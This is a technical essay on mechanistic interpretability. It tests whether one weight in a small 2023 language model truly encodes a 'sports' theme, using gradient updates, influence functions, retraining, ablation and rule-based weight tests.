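| Coordinate 78 | Error at neuron 16 | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −0.001 | +0.01 |
| 0.1 | −0.001 | +0.0005 |
| 2.0 | +0.001 | −0.01 |
| −2.0 | +0.001 | +0.01 |

Tokens therefore group on a weight when their contexts share a large value of the input coordinate and an error in the same direction. If sports text usually has a large positive coordinate 78, and neuron 16 usually promotes the words that come next in it, sports passages will repeatedly raise the weight. A second, unrelated group of texts can raise the weight just as much if it has a large negative coordinate and the opposite error, as in the last row of the table.

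The calculation also shows why a word's presence on the list doesn't reveal its role. "Federer" might be there because reading it makes coordinate 78 large, which would support the input claim. The word "slam" might be there because the model underestimates its probability after "grand", which would support the output claim. "Scoring" might be there only because it occurs in the same passages, which would support neither. The 2023 record can't separate these cases because it has one number per passage, but recording the input and the error at each position would separate them.

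A large error at neuron 16 affects all 200 weights in its row, and a large value at coordinate 78 affects every weight in its column. The researchers report shared columns but don't mention shared rows, which suggests that unusually large inputs did more than unusually large errors to determine which weights stood out. If so, the theme reflects the coordinate at least as much as the weight.

### Imprint and shift

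In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) studied the same calculation for whole matrices. At one position, the gradient of a matrix is an outer product, a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\delta_i x_j$. The gradient for a passage is the sum of these tables over all its positions.

A passage of $n$ tokens can therefore change a matrix in at most $n$ independent directions, however large the matrix is. The researchers checked this on 100 short prompts with GPT-2 and Llama 2. In every layer except the last, the number of directions equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time. The last layer changed in only one direction, because the researchers had trained the models only on the final prediction of each prompt, and no later attention layer could carry the error from that prediction back to earlier positions.

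The sum has a different meaning for each of the two MLP matrices. The update adds scaled copies of the layer's inputs to each neuron's input vector. From the neuron's output vector, it subtracts copies of $g_k$, the error at the layer's output, scaled by the neuron's activation:

$$\Delta W_{\text{in}}[i,:] = -\alpha\sum_k \delta_{k,i}\,x_k, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{out}}[:,i] = -\alpha\sum_k h_{k,i}\,g_k$$

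In the last layer, again without normalisation, $g_k$ is proportional to the average output embedding (row of the output matrix) of the predicted tokens minus the output embedding of the actual next token. Subtracting $g_k$ therefore moves an active neuron's output vector towards the correct token and away from the tokens the model wrongly predicted. Katz and colleagues call this process "imprint and shift" because the first matrix takes in copies of its inputs and the second moves towards the target token's embedding.

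In one example, researchers gave GPT-2 medium the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", which it completed with "Barcelona", and applied a single update towards "Paris". They then projected both sets of vectors in layer 14 onto the vocabulary. The inputs projected to "football" and "golf" at the word "plays", and to "team" at "for". On the output side, the neurons that changed most had moved towards "Paris". When they changed the completion of "Pikachu is a type of" from "Pokémon" to "music", the error vectors had "Pokémon" at one end of the ranked token list and "music" at the other.

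In the Messi example, the neurons that barely changed had a comma, "the" and "and" at the top of their lists, the same tokens that a vector of zeros produces. Common words at the top of a projected update's list may mean only that the update was close to zero.

What happens if the model reads the same text again? For a single position, the neuron's total input changes by

$$\Delta z_i = -\alpha\,\delta_i\,\lVert x\rVert^2$$

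and the change in its output vector adds $-\alpha h_i^2 g$ to the layer's output. The square means that the shift goes in the same direction whether the activation is positive or negative.

The first formula also shows that a single weight contributes little to the change in the neuron's total input. Suppose the 200 input coordinates have an average square of 1, which is roughly what the rescaling step produces early in training. Then $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is 200, and with a learning rate of 5 and an error of −0.001, the neuron's total input rises by 1.0. Coordinate 78, with its value of 2.0, accounts for 0.02 of that rise. So the sports weight would supply only 2% of the change, even in a passage that moved it unusually far.

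The two halves can reinforce each other. If a neuron happens to be active before "slam", the shift raises its score for "slam". This makes the error larger the next time "slam" follows a similar context, so the imprint is larger too. The process slows as the model gets better at predicting the word, because the error shrinks. A neuron with random starting weights could acquire a theme this way, although the same process could also give it several.

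To test the shift by itself, the researchers skipped the gradient calculation and added the target token's embedding directly to one output matrix, scaled by the activations at the last position. On 1,000 facts, this changed GPT-2 XL's answers to the edited prompts about as reliably as established editing methods did. But it worked less well than ROME, one of those methods, on reworded prompts. The shift is therefore enough to change an answer, which doesn't require learning the fact behind it.

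Katz and colleagues studied one prompt at a time, using plain SGD. In a full training run, millions of imprints of different sizes and signs add up, and Adam would also rescale them. Knowing how one passage changes a neuron therefore isn't enough to determine what remains in it after training on all of them.

### Word statistics in the first weights

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives the sum of the weight updates at the start of training. The model it analyzes has attention layers but no MLPs, and its residual stream has a separate coordinate for every token in the vocabulary. In the simplest case, all the model's weights start at zero.

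Such a model gives every token the same probability, $1/|V|$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The first step changes only the output matrix, which becomes the learning rate times a table of word pairs:

$$\bar{B}_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|}$$

$P(i)$ is the share of the text that consists of token $i$, and $P(j\mid i)$ is how often $j$ comes directly after it. Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, "grand" makes up 10% of the text, and "slam" follows it 60% of the time. The entry for the pair is then 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.035. For a word that never follows "grand", the entry is −0.025. After a single step, the model has begun to predict "slam" after "grand".

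The other matrices can't move yet, since the error only reaches them through matrices that are still zero. The value matrices, which determine what information attention moves, start to change in the second step. The matrices that determine where attention looks start in the third. The theorem gives approximations for all of them after $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. For the output matrix and the value matrices, these are

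$$W_O \approx s\eta\,\bar{B}, \qquad V^{(l)} \approx \binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\bar{\Phi}^{\top}\bar{B}^{\top}$$

The table $\bar{\Phi}$ measures how often one token occurs anywhere in the text before another. A third table, $\bar{B}^{\top}\bar{B}$, measures how far two tokens tend to follow the same words, and the approximation for attention combines it with $\bar{\Phi}$. The paper gives examples of each from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories:

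| Statistic | Word | Some of its strongest associations |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram (what comes directly after) | red | ball, balloon, dress, truck |
| Interchangeability (what follows the same words) | happy | sad, excited, scared, angry |
| Context (what occurs earlier in the text) | fish | pond, lake, water, boat |

Each of these statistics could produce a different kind of token cluster. The sports list looks most like the third kind, because "federer" and "slam" share a subject and probably appear in some of the same articles, but they are neither interchangeable nor a common pair.

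The theorem requires a very small random start (or zeros), training on the full dataset at every step, and few layers compared with the length of the text. It also limits the number of steps:

$$s \le \frac{1}{\eta}\min\!\Big(\frac{5}{8\sqrt{T}},\; \frac{1}{12L}\Big)$$

$T$ is the length of each text and $L$ is the number of layers. For the three-layer model in the main experiment, with texts of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, this allows five steps. In practice the approximation held much longer. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998 over 100 epochs (about 3,200 steps).

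With a learning rate ten times as high, all the similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing among 3,000 words, to 5.35. So the model had learned a good deal while its weights still resembled the word statistics.

The researchers also checked that the trained model used these statistics by removing from each matrix its component along the predicted form. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, which is worse than uniform guessing. Removing it from one value matrix at a time gave losses between 6.19 and 6.53, while removing it from the attention matrices made almost no difference.

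Im and colleagues then looked at Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model with MLPs. They couldn't read its weights as tables of tokens, so they fed it one token at a time and compared the similarities between the resulting vectors with the predicted similarities. The match was very strong early in training and weakened later, starting in the earlier layers. Removing the MLPs' contribution changed little except in the first layer. They hypothesize that early MLPs play much the same role as the value matrices.

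That hypothesis is the closest the theory comes to the sports weight, which is in an MLP. The 2023 model also started from random weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and its learning rate was so high that even one step would exceed the theorem's limit.

Even where the conditions hold, the theorem limits only the combined error of all the entries in a matrix, and a single entry can be much smaller than that limit. After five steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the output matrix may differ from its predicted form by up to 0.0019 in total. For a pair of words that makes up one in 10,000 of all pairs, the predicted entry is about 0.0000025, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the actual entry has the same sign.

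The entries in this model at least have labels, because each row and column stands for one token. The 2023 model represented 28,000 words with only 200 coordinates, so training mixed the statistics of many words into each weight.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

A second theory describes the word and context vectors that a model would reach after long training. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) start with a table that has a row for every word and a column for every context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training data and 0 if it never does. They then subtract each column's average. In this theory, the model's vectors line up with the singular vectors of the resulting table, and the paper calls each singular direction a concept. The theory behind susceptibility clusters uses a similar table, but with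 the true probabilities.

Take four words and six contexts. Either "match" or "final" can follow the first context, and either "siege" or "army" can follow the second. Each of the other four contexts allows only one word:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows stand for "match", "final", "siege" and "army", in that order. Subtracting the column averages leaves a table with three concepts, whose singular values are about 1.73, 1 and 1. The first concept separates the two sports words from the two war words. The other two can be chosen so that one separates "match" from "final" and the other separates "siege" from "army".

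Larger concepts develop first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that, for small starting weights and a small learning rate, each concept appears quite suddenly, at a time inversely proportional to its singular value. In the example, the difference between sport and war would take 58% as long to appear as the finer differences. The proof is for a squared-error loss, but language models are trained on cross-entropy.

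For cross-entropy, the evidence comes from an experiment in which a two-layer transformer was trained on artificial sentences about plants and animals. The model could tell the two apart by epoch 20, but only learned finer categories, such as "lives in water", between epochs 40 and 200. If real models behave similarly, a weight could come to encode a broad theme like sport early in training and a narrower one later, and a token list that pools all of training would mix the two.

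The example also shows why some concepts are unreadable. The last two singular values are equal, which allows the same kind of mixing as in a weight matrix. One valid mixture puts "match" and "siege" against "final" and "army", which has no obvious theme. The researchers also generally couldn't interpret single concepts from real text, using 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from WikiText-2, the corpus behind the sports list. Groups of words that had the same signs on the top five to seven concepts were much clearer, and included months, numbers and units. Most of the readable groups were grammatical, which the researchers attribute to the small samples and short contexts.

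A theme in this theory is therefore a combination of directions. The theory also leaves open how these directions lie relative to the model's coordinates. It gives the word vectors as

$$W = U\,\Sigma^{1/2}R$$

where $U$ holds the concepts, $\Sigma$ their singular values, and $R$ is a rotation that the theory doesn't determine. The theory also assumes at least as many coordinates as words, an assumption that practical models, including the 2023 one, violate.

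Both theories help explain why a model trained on Wikipedia would give sports words related vectors, but not why the theme should show up in one particular weight. Explaining that still requires the update formula, a coordinate that happens to be large in sports text, and a neuron whose errors on that text mostly have the same sign.

### Other causes of the same cluster

The update formula doesn't contain anything about themes, only inputs and errors, so other properties of sports passages could explain the list as well.

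One possible explanation is that sports text contains many rare names. In the output error, the coefficient of the correct token is its probability minus one. If the model gives the next word a probability of 0.9, the coefficient is −0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is −0.99, and at one in 28,000 it is almost −1. Names that the model can't predict therefore have coefficients close to the largest possible size. A passage full of tennis players' names might enter the weight's sample because it is hard to predict, in which case a passage full of Hungarian composers' names could have entered it too.

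A second possibility is that a single long article produced the cluster. Its passages have similar contexts, so they add similar vectors to the same neurons in every epoch. These updates really change the weight and may give it a role in remembering the article, so the effect is more than a counting problem caused by words that occur in bursts. If the model memorises the article, its errors on those passages shrink, so the updates should be largest in the early epochs.

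The format of match reports could matter too, because they contain scores, years and dashes, and every position in a passage contributes to the gradient. The 2023 post prints six passages in which switching off "neuron 78" changed a prediction, and they include "10 – 4", "2 – 2" and "4 – 2". Perhaps coordinate 78 is large after a number and a dash. This pattern probably wouldn't show up in the list of words, because dashes and digits are common throughout Wikipedia and a ranking by relative frequency favours words like "federer".

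Finally, later training may have undone the changes, and the 2023 ranking by size would not show this. Opposing updates are a normal part of training. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* splits the gradient into a part that raises the score of the correct token and a part that lowers the scores of the others. During training the two parts become systematically opposed, until a change that lowers the loss along one raises it along the other.

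However, an effect can disappear from a model's behaviour and still leave traces in its weights. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), researchers trained speech models on one language and then switched them to another. When they then trained the models on German, those that had started with German reached 70% accuracy in 12.8% fewer steps than those that had started with English. The advantage disappeared when they removed the earliest layers. If later text returned the sports weight to its old value, some of what the model had learned from the sports passages could still be in other weights.

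Each of these causes suggests a different check:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Rare words | See whether equally surprising passages on other subjects move the weight as much |
| One article | Train again without that article |
| Format | Replace the sports words, keep the scores and dates, and recompute the gradient |
| Changes later undone | Add up the signed changes from sports passages and follow the weight's value over time |

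Checking for format is especially easy because it requires a saved copy of the model but no further training. If the edited passages still give large gradients of the same sign, sport isn't the reason.

### Estimating a passage's lasting influence

A large update shows that a passage pushed on a weight, but the researcher wants to know how the trained model would differ without that passage. Influence functions estimate this without retraining. Suppose a model has a single weight, and its average loss near the minimum is

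$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}h\,(w-w^*)^2$$

If one passage counts slightly more, by an amount $\epsilon$, and the gradient of its loss is $g$, the minimum moves by $-\epsilon g/h$. The curvature $h$ measures how strongly the rest of the data holds the weight in place. With $g = -0.4$, $h = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the weight rises by 0.002. With $h = 20$, it rises by only 0.0002. A passage can therefore cause a large update but have little lasting influence, because other text pushes the weight back.

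With many weights, a matrix of curvatures $H$, known as the Hessian, takes the place of $h$. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use this to connect training passages with one part of a model. They choose a function $f$ that measures what the part does, and calculate the influence of a passage $z$ as

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The gradients and curvature cover only the weights of the part in question. A positive value means giving the passage more weight in training should strengthen the behaviour that $f$ measures.

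$H$ is large even for a small part. A 200 by 200 matrix has 40,000 weights, so its Hessian has 1.6 billion entries. Chen and colleagues approximate it from two much smaller tables, one for how the inputs vary together and one for how the errors do. Inputs and errors are also the two quantities in the update of a single weight.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is clearly false when Chen and colleagues apply it, because the model is still learning. Influence scores are therefore predictions, and the convincing evidence comes from retraining the model.

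### Training again on different data

Chen and colleagues did this for attention heads in four Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is "A", the head raises the score of "B". A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one.

For induction heads, the function $f$ measured how much the head raised the score of the correct token in random sequences that repeat. The researchers calculated the influence of every sample the model trained on while the head formed, about a million samples for the smallest model. They then retrained the models with the same settings, data order and random seeds, either ignoring the gradients of the most influential samples or adding extra copies of them. They changed at most about 10% of the samples, and did the same with equal numbers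 of random samples as a control.

Removing the influential samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing random samples had almost no effect. These results are much stronger evidence than a list of tokens from large updates, because the researchers changed the data and saw the predicted change in the model.

But the heads still formed eventually, and reached similar strength with or without the influential samples. An induction head continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples during part of its formation. These results show only that the selected samples affect how quickly the heads develop, although the paper calls them necessary. Almost any ordinary text contains some repetition, and enough of it is apparently sufficient. Similarly, if removing sports passages delayed the development of the sports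 weight, it wouldn't follow that text about sport was necessary for the weight to develop.

The influential samples also show how labels based on tokens can mislead. Many were repetitive code, mathematical markup or apparent rubbish, such as one short string repeated many times. One was a settings file with entries for "ANSIBrightBlueColor", "ANSIBrightCyanColor" and "ANSIBrightGreenColor". Someone who listed this file's tokens might well label the head "colours", although the file's useful property was its repetition.

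A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers had a language model describe the structure of the 2,000 most influential samples and write programs that generated new text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the period from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. The generated text could have quite different content from the samples, so its structure probably caused the increase.

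They also tried a stricter control than random samples, using text that had the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the influential samples, came from similar sources and was similarly unpredictable. This text had a weaker effect than the influential samples, so the influence scores reflected more than repetition. A test of the sports weight would need a similar control, matched for difficulty and format, because random Wikipedia passages differ from match reports in many ways besides their subject.

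Other evidence suggests that influential training examples often don't match the theme of what they influence. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled selections of data to test three influence methods. High-scoring samples were relevant on average but did not always contain the grammatical property or fact in question. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) studied how fine-tuning linked a sparse autoencoder feature to refusals. The feature's label concerned descriptions of religious and ethnic groups, but all the training examples strengthened the link, including harmless requests that the model was supposed to answer.

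Chen and colleagues propose a version of their method for MLP neurons, in which $f$ is the neuron's activation on text that should trigger it and the weights are the neuron's input and output weights, but they didn't retrain a model to test it. Their method also covers only a passage's direct effect on the chosen part of the model. Text might instead influence the sports weight mainly by changing earlier layers, which would change the value of coordinate 78.

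Choosing which unit to study was a problem even for attention heads. Samples selected for one induction head also strengthened or weakened others, so they were relevant to copying in general, not just that head. In the largest model, some heads lost their role during the interventions while others became stronger. One head's score fell by 0.26, and a researcher who watched only that head would have misjudged the effect on the model.

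Such tests are rare partly because they take a lot of compute. The experiments by Chen and colleagues took about 800 GPU-hours, and the retraining used to check influence scores in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700. The 2023 model is small enough that compute is not an obstacle. Someone could train it again from the same random start, with the data in the same order, but ignore the gradients from sports passages and see what value weight 3278 ends up with.

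Researchers would have to repeat the training run several times with different control passages removed, because almost any change to the data will alter the final value of a weight. If removing matched passages about music or history changed the weight as much as removing those about sport, there would be no reason to think that sport played a special part in training it.

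## Testing the interpretation by switching the unit off

Ablation can show what a weight does now using only the finished model. This takes much less computation than finding out which text shaped the weight, which can require a whole new training run. If a unit's role has to do with sport, setting the unit to zero should mostly affect predictions in text about sport.

### The "war" neuron and the "sports" unit

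The 2023 researchers switched off whole columns (or possibly rows) of weights, so they never tested the sports weight by itself. For each token, they took the positions where the model's top prediction was that token before the ablation, after it, or both, and calculated how often the top prediction had changed. The table shows some results for the "war" neuron, the "sports" unit (index 78), and neuron 173, a third-layer neuron that their method had linked to a wide range of words.

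| Unit | Token | On the unit's list? | Positions | Changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "War" neuron | war | yes | 232 | 130 | 56.0% |
| | film | no | 74 | 42 | 56.8% |
| | brigade | no | 25 | 14 | 56.0% |
| | kakapo | no | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| "Sports" unit | season | yes | 130 | 18 | 13.8% |
| | game | yes | 211 | 28 | 13.3% |
| | forces | no | 29 | 4 | 13.8% |
| Neuron 173 | season | yes | 15 | 4 | 26.7% |
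| | game | yes | 76 | 22 | 28.9% |
| | war | yes | 29 | 7 | 24.1% |

(The post labels the number of positions as a count of changes, but the share it prints for "war", 0.560345, is 130 divided by 232.)

The researchers considered the effect strong on "war" and less prominent on the sports words. A first-layer neuron's list matched the effects far less well. Switching the neuron off changed predictions involving 330 different tokens, and only eight of these were on its list, most of them numbers. When the researchers ranked the 330 tokens by share, the first one from the list was 128 places down.

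The comparison with neuron 173 weakens the case for the sports label. Switching off neuron 173, which nobody had called a sports neuron, changed "season" and "game" about twice as often as switching off the sports unit did. The tests used different passages for each unit, so the shares aren't strictly comparable, and 15 positions are very few. But there is no sign here that the sports unit has a special role in predicting sports words. The "war" neuron does better in the same comparison, with 56% against 24%.

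Even the "war" result is hard to interpret. "Film" and "brigade" changed just as often, and the table doesn't mark either as a word from the list (although the post's appendix does include "film" for this neuron). A share can also be high for a trivial reason, since a token that becomes the top prediction only after the ablation automatically has a share of 100%. This may have happened with "kakapo", a flightless parrot.

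The post gives five examples for "war". In all of them, the intact model predicted a marker that stands for any word outside the vocabulary, and the ablated model predicted "war". Suppose the marker's score is 3.1, the score of "war" is 3.0, and the neuron contributes 0.2 to the marker. Without the neuron, the marker's score falls to 2.9 and "war" becomes the top prediction, although its own score hasn't changed. The neuron might just raise the marker's score everywhere, and "war" might appear because the passage is about a war and the rest of the model already ranked it second. The examples for a neuron linked to "number" also fit this explanation, since the marker is the other prediction in four out of five. Recording the change in each token's score would show whether this explanation is right.

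In all 16 examples the post prints for the "war", "sports" and "number" units, the intact and ablated models both made wrong predictions. After "throughout the", for example, the intact model predicted the marker, the ablated model predicted "war", and the article continued with "country". So the examples show that these units can affect which wrong word the model ranks first, but not that they help it predict text about war or sport. Measuring the change in cross-entropy would be more informative, and would also detect cases where the right word's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.1 while another word remains the top prediction.

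Finally, the researchers ran the test on the same passages that had produced the token lists. "War" was on the list because these passages mention war unusually often, which also gave the model more occasions than usual to predict the word. The results can't show how the neuron behaves in other text.

### A test for single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim designed a test that avoids most of these problems. Their goal, as quoted in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), was to "write a regex or Python function that correctly predicts when this weight matters". (A regex is a pattern for searching text.) Unlike a label such as "sports terms", a Python function gives a definite answer at every position, so a program can check it.

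The procedure for each weight is as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero everywhere, run the model on a body of text, and compute the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction at every position.
2. Rank the positions by KL divergence and keep the top ones that together make up 90% of the total.
3. Show these positions to a language model and have it write a short Python rule for when the weight matters. The rule can use the current token and up to eight tokens on either side. Repeat this until there are 100 candidate rules.
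4. For each rule, run the model twice more. In one run the weight is active only where the rule holds, and in the other it is active only where the rule doesn't hold.
5. Score the rules, keep the best one, and score it again on held-out text.

The scores compare four values of the cross-entropy. Let $C_0$ be the value for the intact model, $C_{\text{abl}}$ the value with the weight set to zero everywhere, $C_{\text{rule}}$ the value with the weight active only where the rule holds, and $C_{\text{rest}}$ the value with the weight active only elsewhere. Then

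$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{C_{\text{rule}}-C_0}{C_{\text{abl}}-C_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1-\frac{C_{\text{rest}}-C_0}{C_{\text{abl}}-C_0}$$

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1-\text{inverse})$$

Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that comes back when the weight is active only where the rule holds. Inverse is the share that comes back when it is active only where the rule doesn't hold. A good rule has a high recovery and a low inverse. To pass, a rule must score at least 0.75 and hold at no more than half of all positions.

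Suppose the intact model has a cross-entropy of 2.34000, and setting the weight to zero raises it to 2.34040. With the weight active only where the rule holds, the cross-entropy is 2.34004, so the recovery is 1 − 0.00004/0.00040 = 0.90. With the weight active only elsewhere, it is 2.34034, so the inverse is 0.15. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.85 here, so this rule passes. A weight with an effect as small as 0.0004 can still fit a rule well. The weight that matters at `import` and `from` has an effect of about that size, and its rule had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

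Recovery and inverse are both needed because attention carries information between positions, so the weight's effects at different positions can depend on each other. If the effects were independent, the two numbers would always add up to one, and either would be enough. But the weight may need to be active at two positions for its activity at either to be useful. A rule that covers only one of them then gets a low recovery without a correspondingly high inverse.

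A rule may cover at most half the text, because otherwise it could score well just by covering nearly everything. A rule that holds at a random 90% of positions would restore about 90% of the effect, leave about 10% for the remaining positions, and score 0.9 despite containing no information about the weight. A random rule that covers a fraction $p$ of the text has a recovery of about $p$ and an inverse of about $1-p$, so its score is about $p$, which the limit keeps to at most 0.5.

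This argument holds on average, but a rule can score higher by chance when only a few positions matter. If three positions account for a weight's entire effect, a random rule that covers half the text includes all three one time in eight and then scores 1. Among 100 such rules, at least one almost certainly would. The candidate rules aren't random, but the best of 100 can still score well because it happens to cover a few positions in one sample of text. Testing it on held-out text corrects for this, since those positions won't be there.

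The score can pass an incomplete rule, even on held-out text. The procedure finds positions by KL divergence, which is never negative, but it scores rules by cross-entropy, where improvements at some positions cancel harm at others. Suppose a weight lowers the average cross-entropy by 0.0010 at commas and raises it by 0.0006 at digits. Ablation then raises the cross-entropy by 0.0004. A rule for commas alone has a recovery of 2.5 and an inverse of −1.5, so it passes easily despite omitting the digits, where the weight also has a substantial effect. A recovery above 1 is a warning that the rule may have left out positions like these.

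### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ran the procedure on randomly chosen nonzero weights from four models. One is the sparse model trained on Python code from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Two more were trained on simple stories and have the same architecture, but only one is sparse. The fourth is Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

On the text the language model had seen when writing the rules, 37.3% of the code model's weights passed, compared with 12.0% of Pythia's. On held-out text, the code model's rate hardly fell, while Pythia's fell by more than half. The researchers then scored each rule on ten separate samples of held-out text. Under the strictest test, a weight passed only if its held-out score cleared the threshold and was reliably above the level expected for a weight that no rule describes.

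| Model | Passed on held-out text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Code, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Stories, sparse | about 17% | about 10% |
| Stories, dense | about 9% | about 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they share an architecture and a body of text. The sparse model's rate was about twice as high as the dense model's on held-out text, and nearly seven times as high under the strictest test.

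The researchers also measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the weights and how much came from the sample of text. The weights accounted for 85 to 90% of the variation in the sparse models but 47% in Pythia, so about half of the apparent differences between Pythia's weights came from which text happened to be in the sample.

Other published rates for the same work differ. A workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, the rates on held-out text. The full paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column of the table. Anyone who quotes one of these numbers should state which test it comes from.

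The pass rates are not fixed properties of the models, because they depend heavily on who writes the rules. When the researchers compared four language models as rule writers, the share of weights that passed differed by up to 30 percentage points, with stronger writers finding more rules that worked. A weight can therefore fail because the writer missed a rule that exists. The ranking of the four models being interpreted is much better established than the rates, because it stayed the same with every writer, at every threshold the researchers tried, and with anything from 1 to 150 candidate rules per weight.

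A weight can also fail the test because switching it off barely changes the cross-entropy. Across the four models, these effects ranged from about one thousandth to less than one millionth. The scores divide by the effect, so if it is 0.000001, a numerical error half that size shifts the recovery by 0.5. Weights with larger effects passed more often, and dense models have few of those. Some of the gap between sparse and dense models may therefore come from the difficulty of measuring the small effects of individual dense weights. Failing the test doesn't prove that a weight has no theme.

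A theme like sport would also be hard to express as a rule. Most of the successful rules check a single token, such as whether it is a digit or a fragment from the middle of a word. Fewer check a neighbouring token, such as whether the previous word ends in "-ed". A rule for sport would have to list the words one by one, and would treat "final" in a tennis report the same as "final" in a court judgment. The researchers point out that weights with such roles count as failures even if a person could describe them easily. They also took the held-out text from the same source as the rest, so a rule that passes on Wikipedia might fail on novels.

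### What a list of tokens leaves out

One weight in the code model lowers the probability of a closing quotation mark while the model is still inside a string (text between quotation marks). The best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98. A negative score means, roughly, that the rule picked out places where the weight did the opposite of what it does overall. When the rules could also be based on the eight preceding tokens, the best score rose to 0.83.

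The quotation mark that opens a string can look exactly like the one that closes it, and only the earlier text shows which it is. A list of the tokens where this weight matters would probably contain quotation marks and pieces of strings. Someone could reasonably label the weight "quotation marks", but that label would also cover many places where the weight doesn't matter. Collecting more tokens wouldn't help, because the limitation is in the list itself.

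A neuron in the sparse story model shows a different kind of loss. Its activations are highest on verbs of speaking, such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", and lowest on "is" and "are". From the activations alone, it looks like a detector for speech verbs. It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the largest effects. (The other 66 had effects too small to measure.) They sorted the 20 by the rules that the language model wrote:

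| When the weights matter | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Speech verbs, which they push up | 6 |
| Words such as "thought", "believed" and "thanks", which they push down | 3 |
| "Would" and "could", which it pushes down | 1 |
| Commas and full stops between clauses | 7 |
| Narrower patterns, such as "as" or "called out" | 3 |

A list of the neuron's top tokens would show only the effect of the first group. "Thought" and "believed" wouldn't appear, because the weights that respond to them keep the neuron from activating. These weights may be necessary if verbs of thinking and speaking have similar vectors in the residual stream, since the first six weights alone would then respond to both.

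The neuron's strong response to "is" and "are" is probably less important than it looks. The neuron's value averages −2.0 before the model's nonlinear function, GELU, and falls to about −7 on these words. GELU turns −2.0 into about −0.05 and −7 into practically zero, so the neuron outputs almost nothing in either case, compared with more than 3 on the strongest speech verbs. A list of the most negative values before GELU would prominently include "is" and "are", but ablation measures the effect that remains after GELU.

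The grouping is partly interpretation. The rule for "would" and "could" had a recovery of only 0.27 and an inverse of 0.73, well short of the threshold, but the researchers kept it because it made sense beside the others. The rule for "as" had a recovery of 1.22, meaning the model predicted slightly better when the weight was active only at "as" than when it was active everywhere, so the weight somewhat worsens predictions elsewhere.

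These rules describe only when a weight matters. Even if a rule for the sports weight held at "federer" and scored 1, someone would still have to check which tokens gain and lose probability at those positions, and trace the weight's effect through neuron 16, to learn what the weight does there.

### When other parts of the model compensate

Sometimes a unit has a small effect because other parts of the model make up for its absence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on a different prompt, and measured how much the score of the model's top token fell. When they did this to attention layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. Measuring only the final effect would have underestimated these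 layers' contribution by a factor of more than three.

Part of the recovery came from another attention layer, which increased its contribution. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the top token's score and lowered it less after the ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) explains the MLP effect with a simple case. An attention head adds 1.0 to a token's score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the signal the neuron was opposing, so the neuron stops subtracting and the score falls by only 0.3, which makes it look as if the model has repaired itself.

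Rushing and Nanda looked at single attention heads on ordinary text, and found that the compensation was partial and erratic. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and exceed the original loss on another. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to the final normalisation. If the residual stream has size $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, the score of the correct token changes by

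$$\Delta = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own contribution. Suppose the token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the residual stream from 10 to 9.8. Dividing by the smaller number makes everything that remains about 2% larger. This adds 0.31 to the score, while losing the head takes away 0.51. The score therefore falls by only 0.20, and no other part of the model has changed what it does.

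Setting a unit to zero is especially likely to shrink the residual stream. For one head that Rushing and Nanda studied, zeroing the output did so on every token where the head was important, while replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text did so on 91% of those tokens. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalisation fixed during the experiment.

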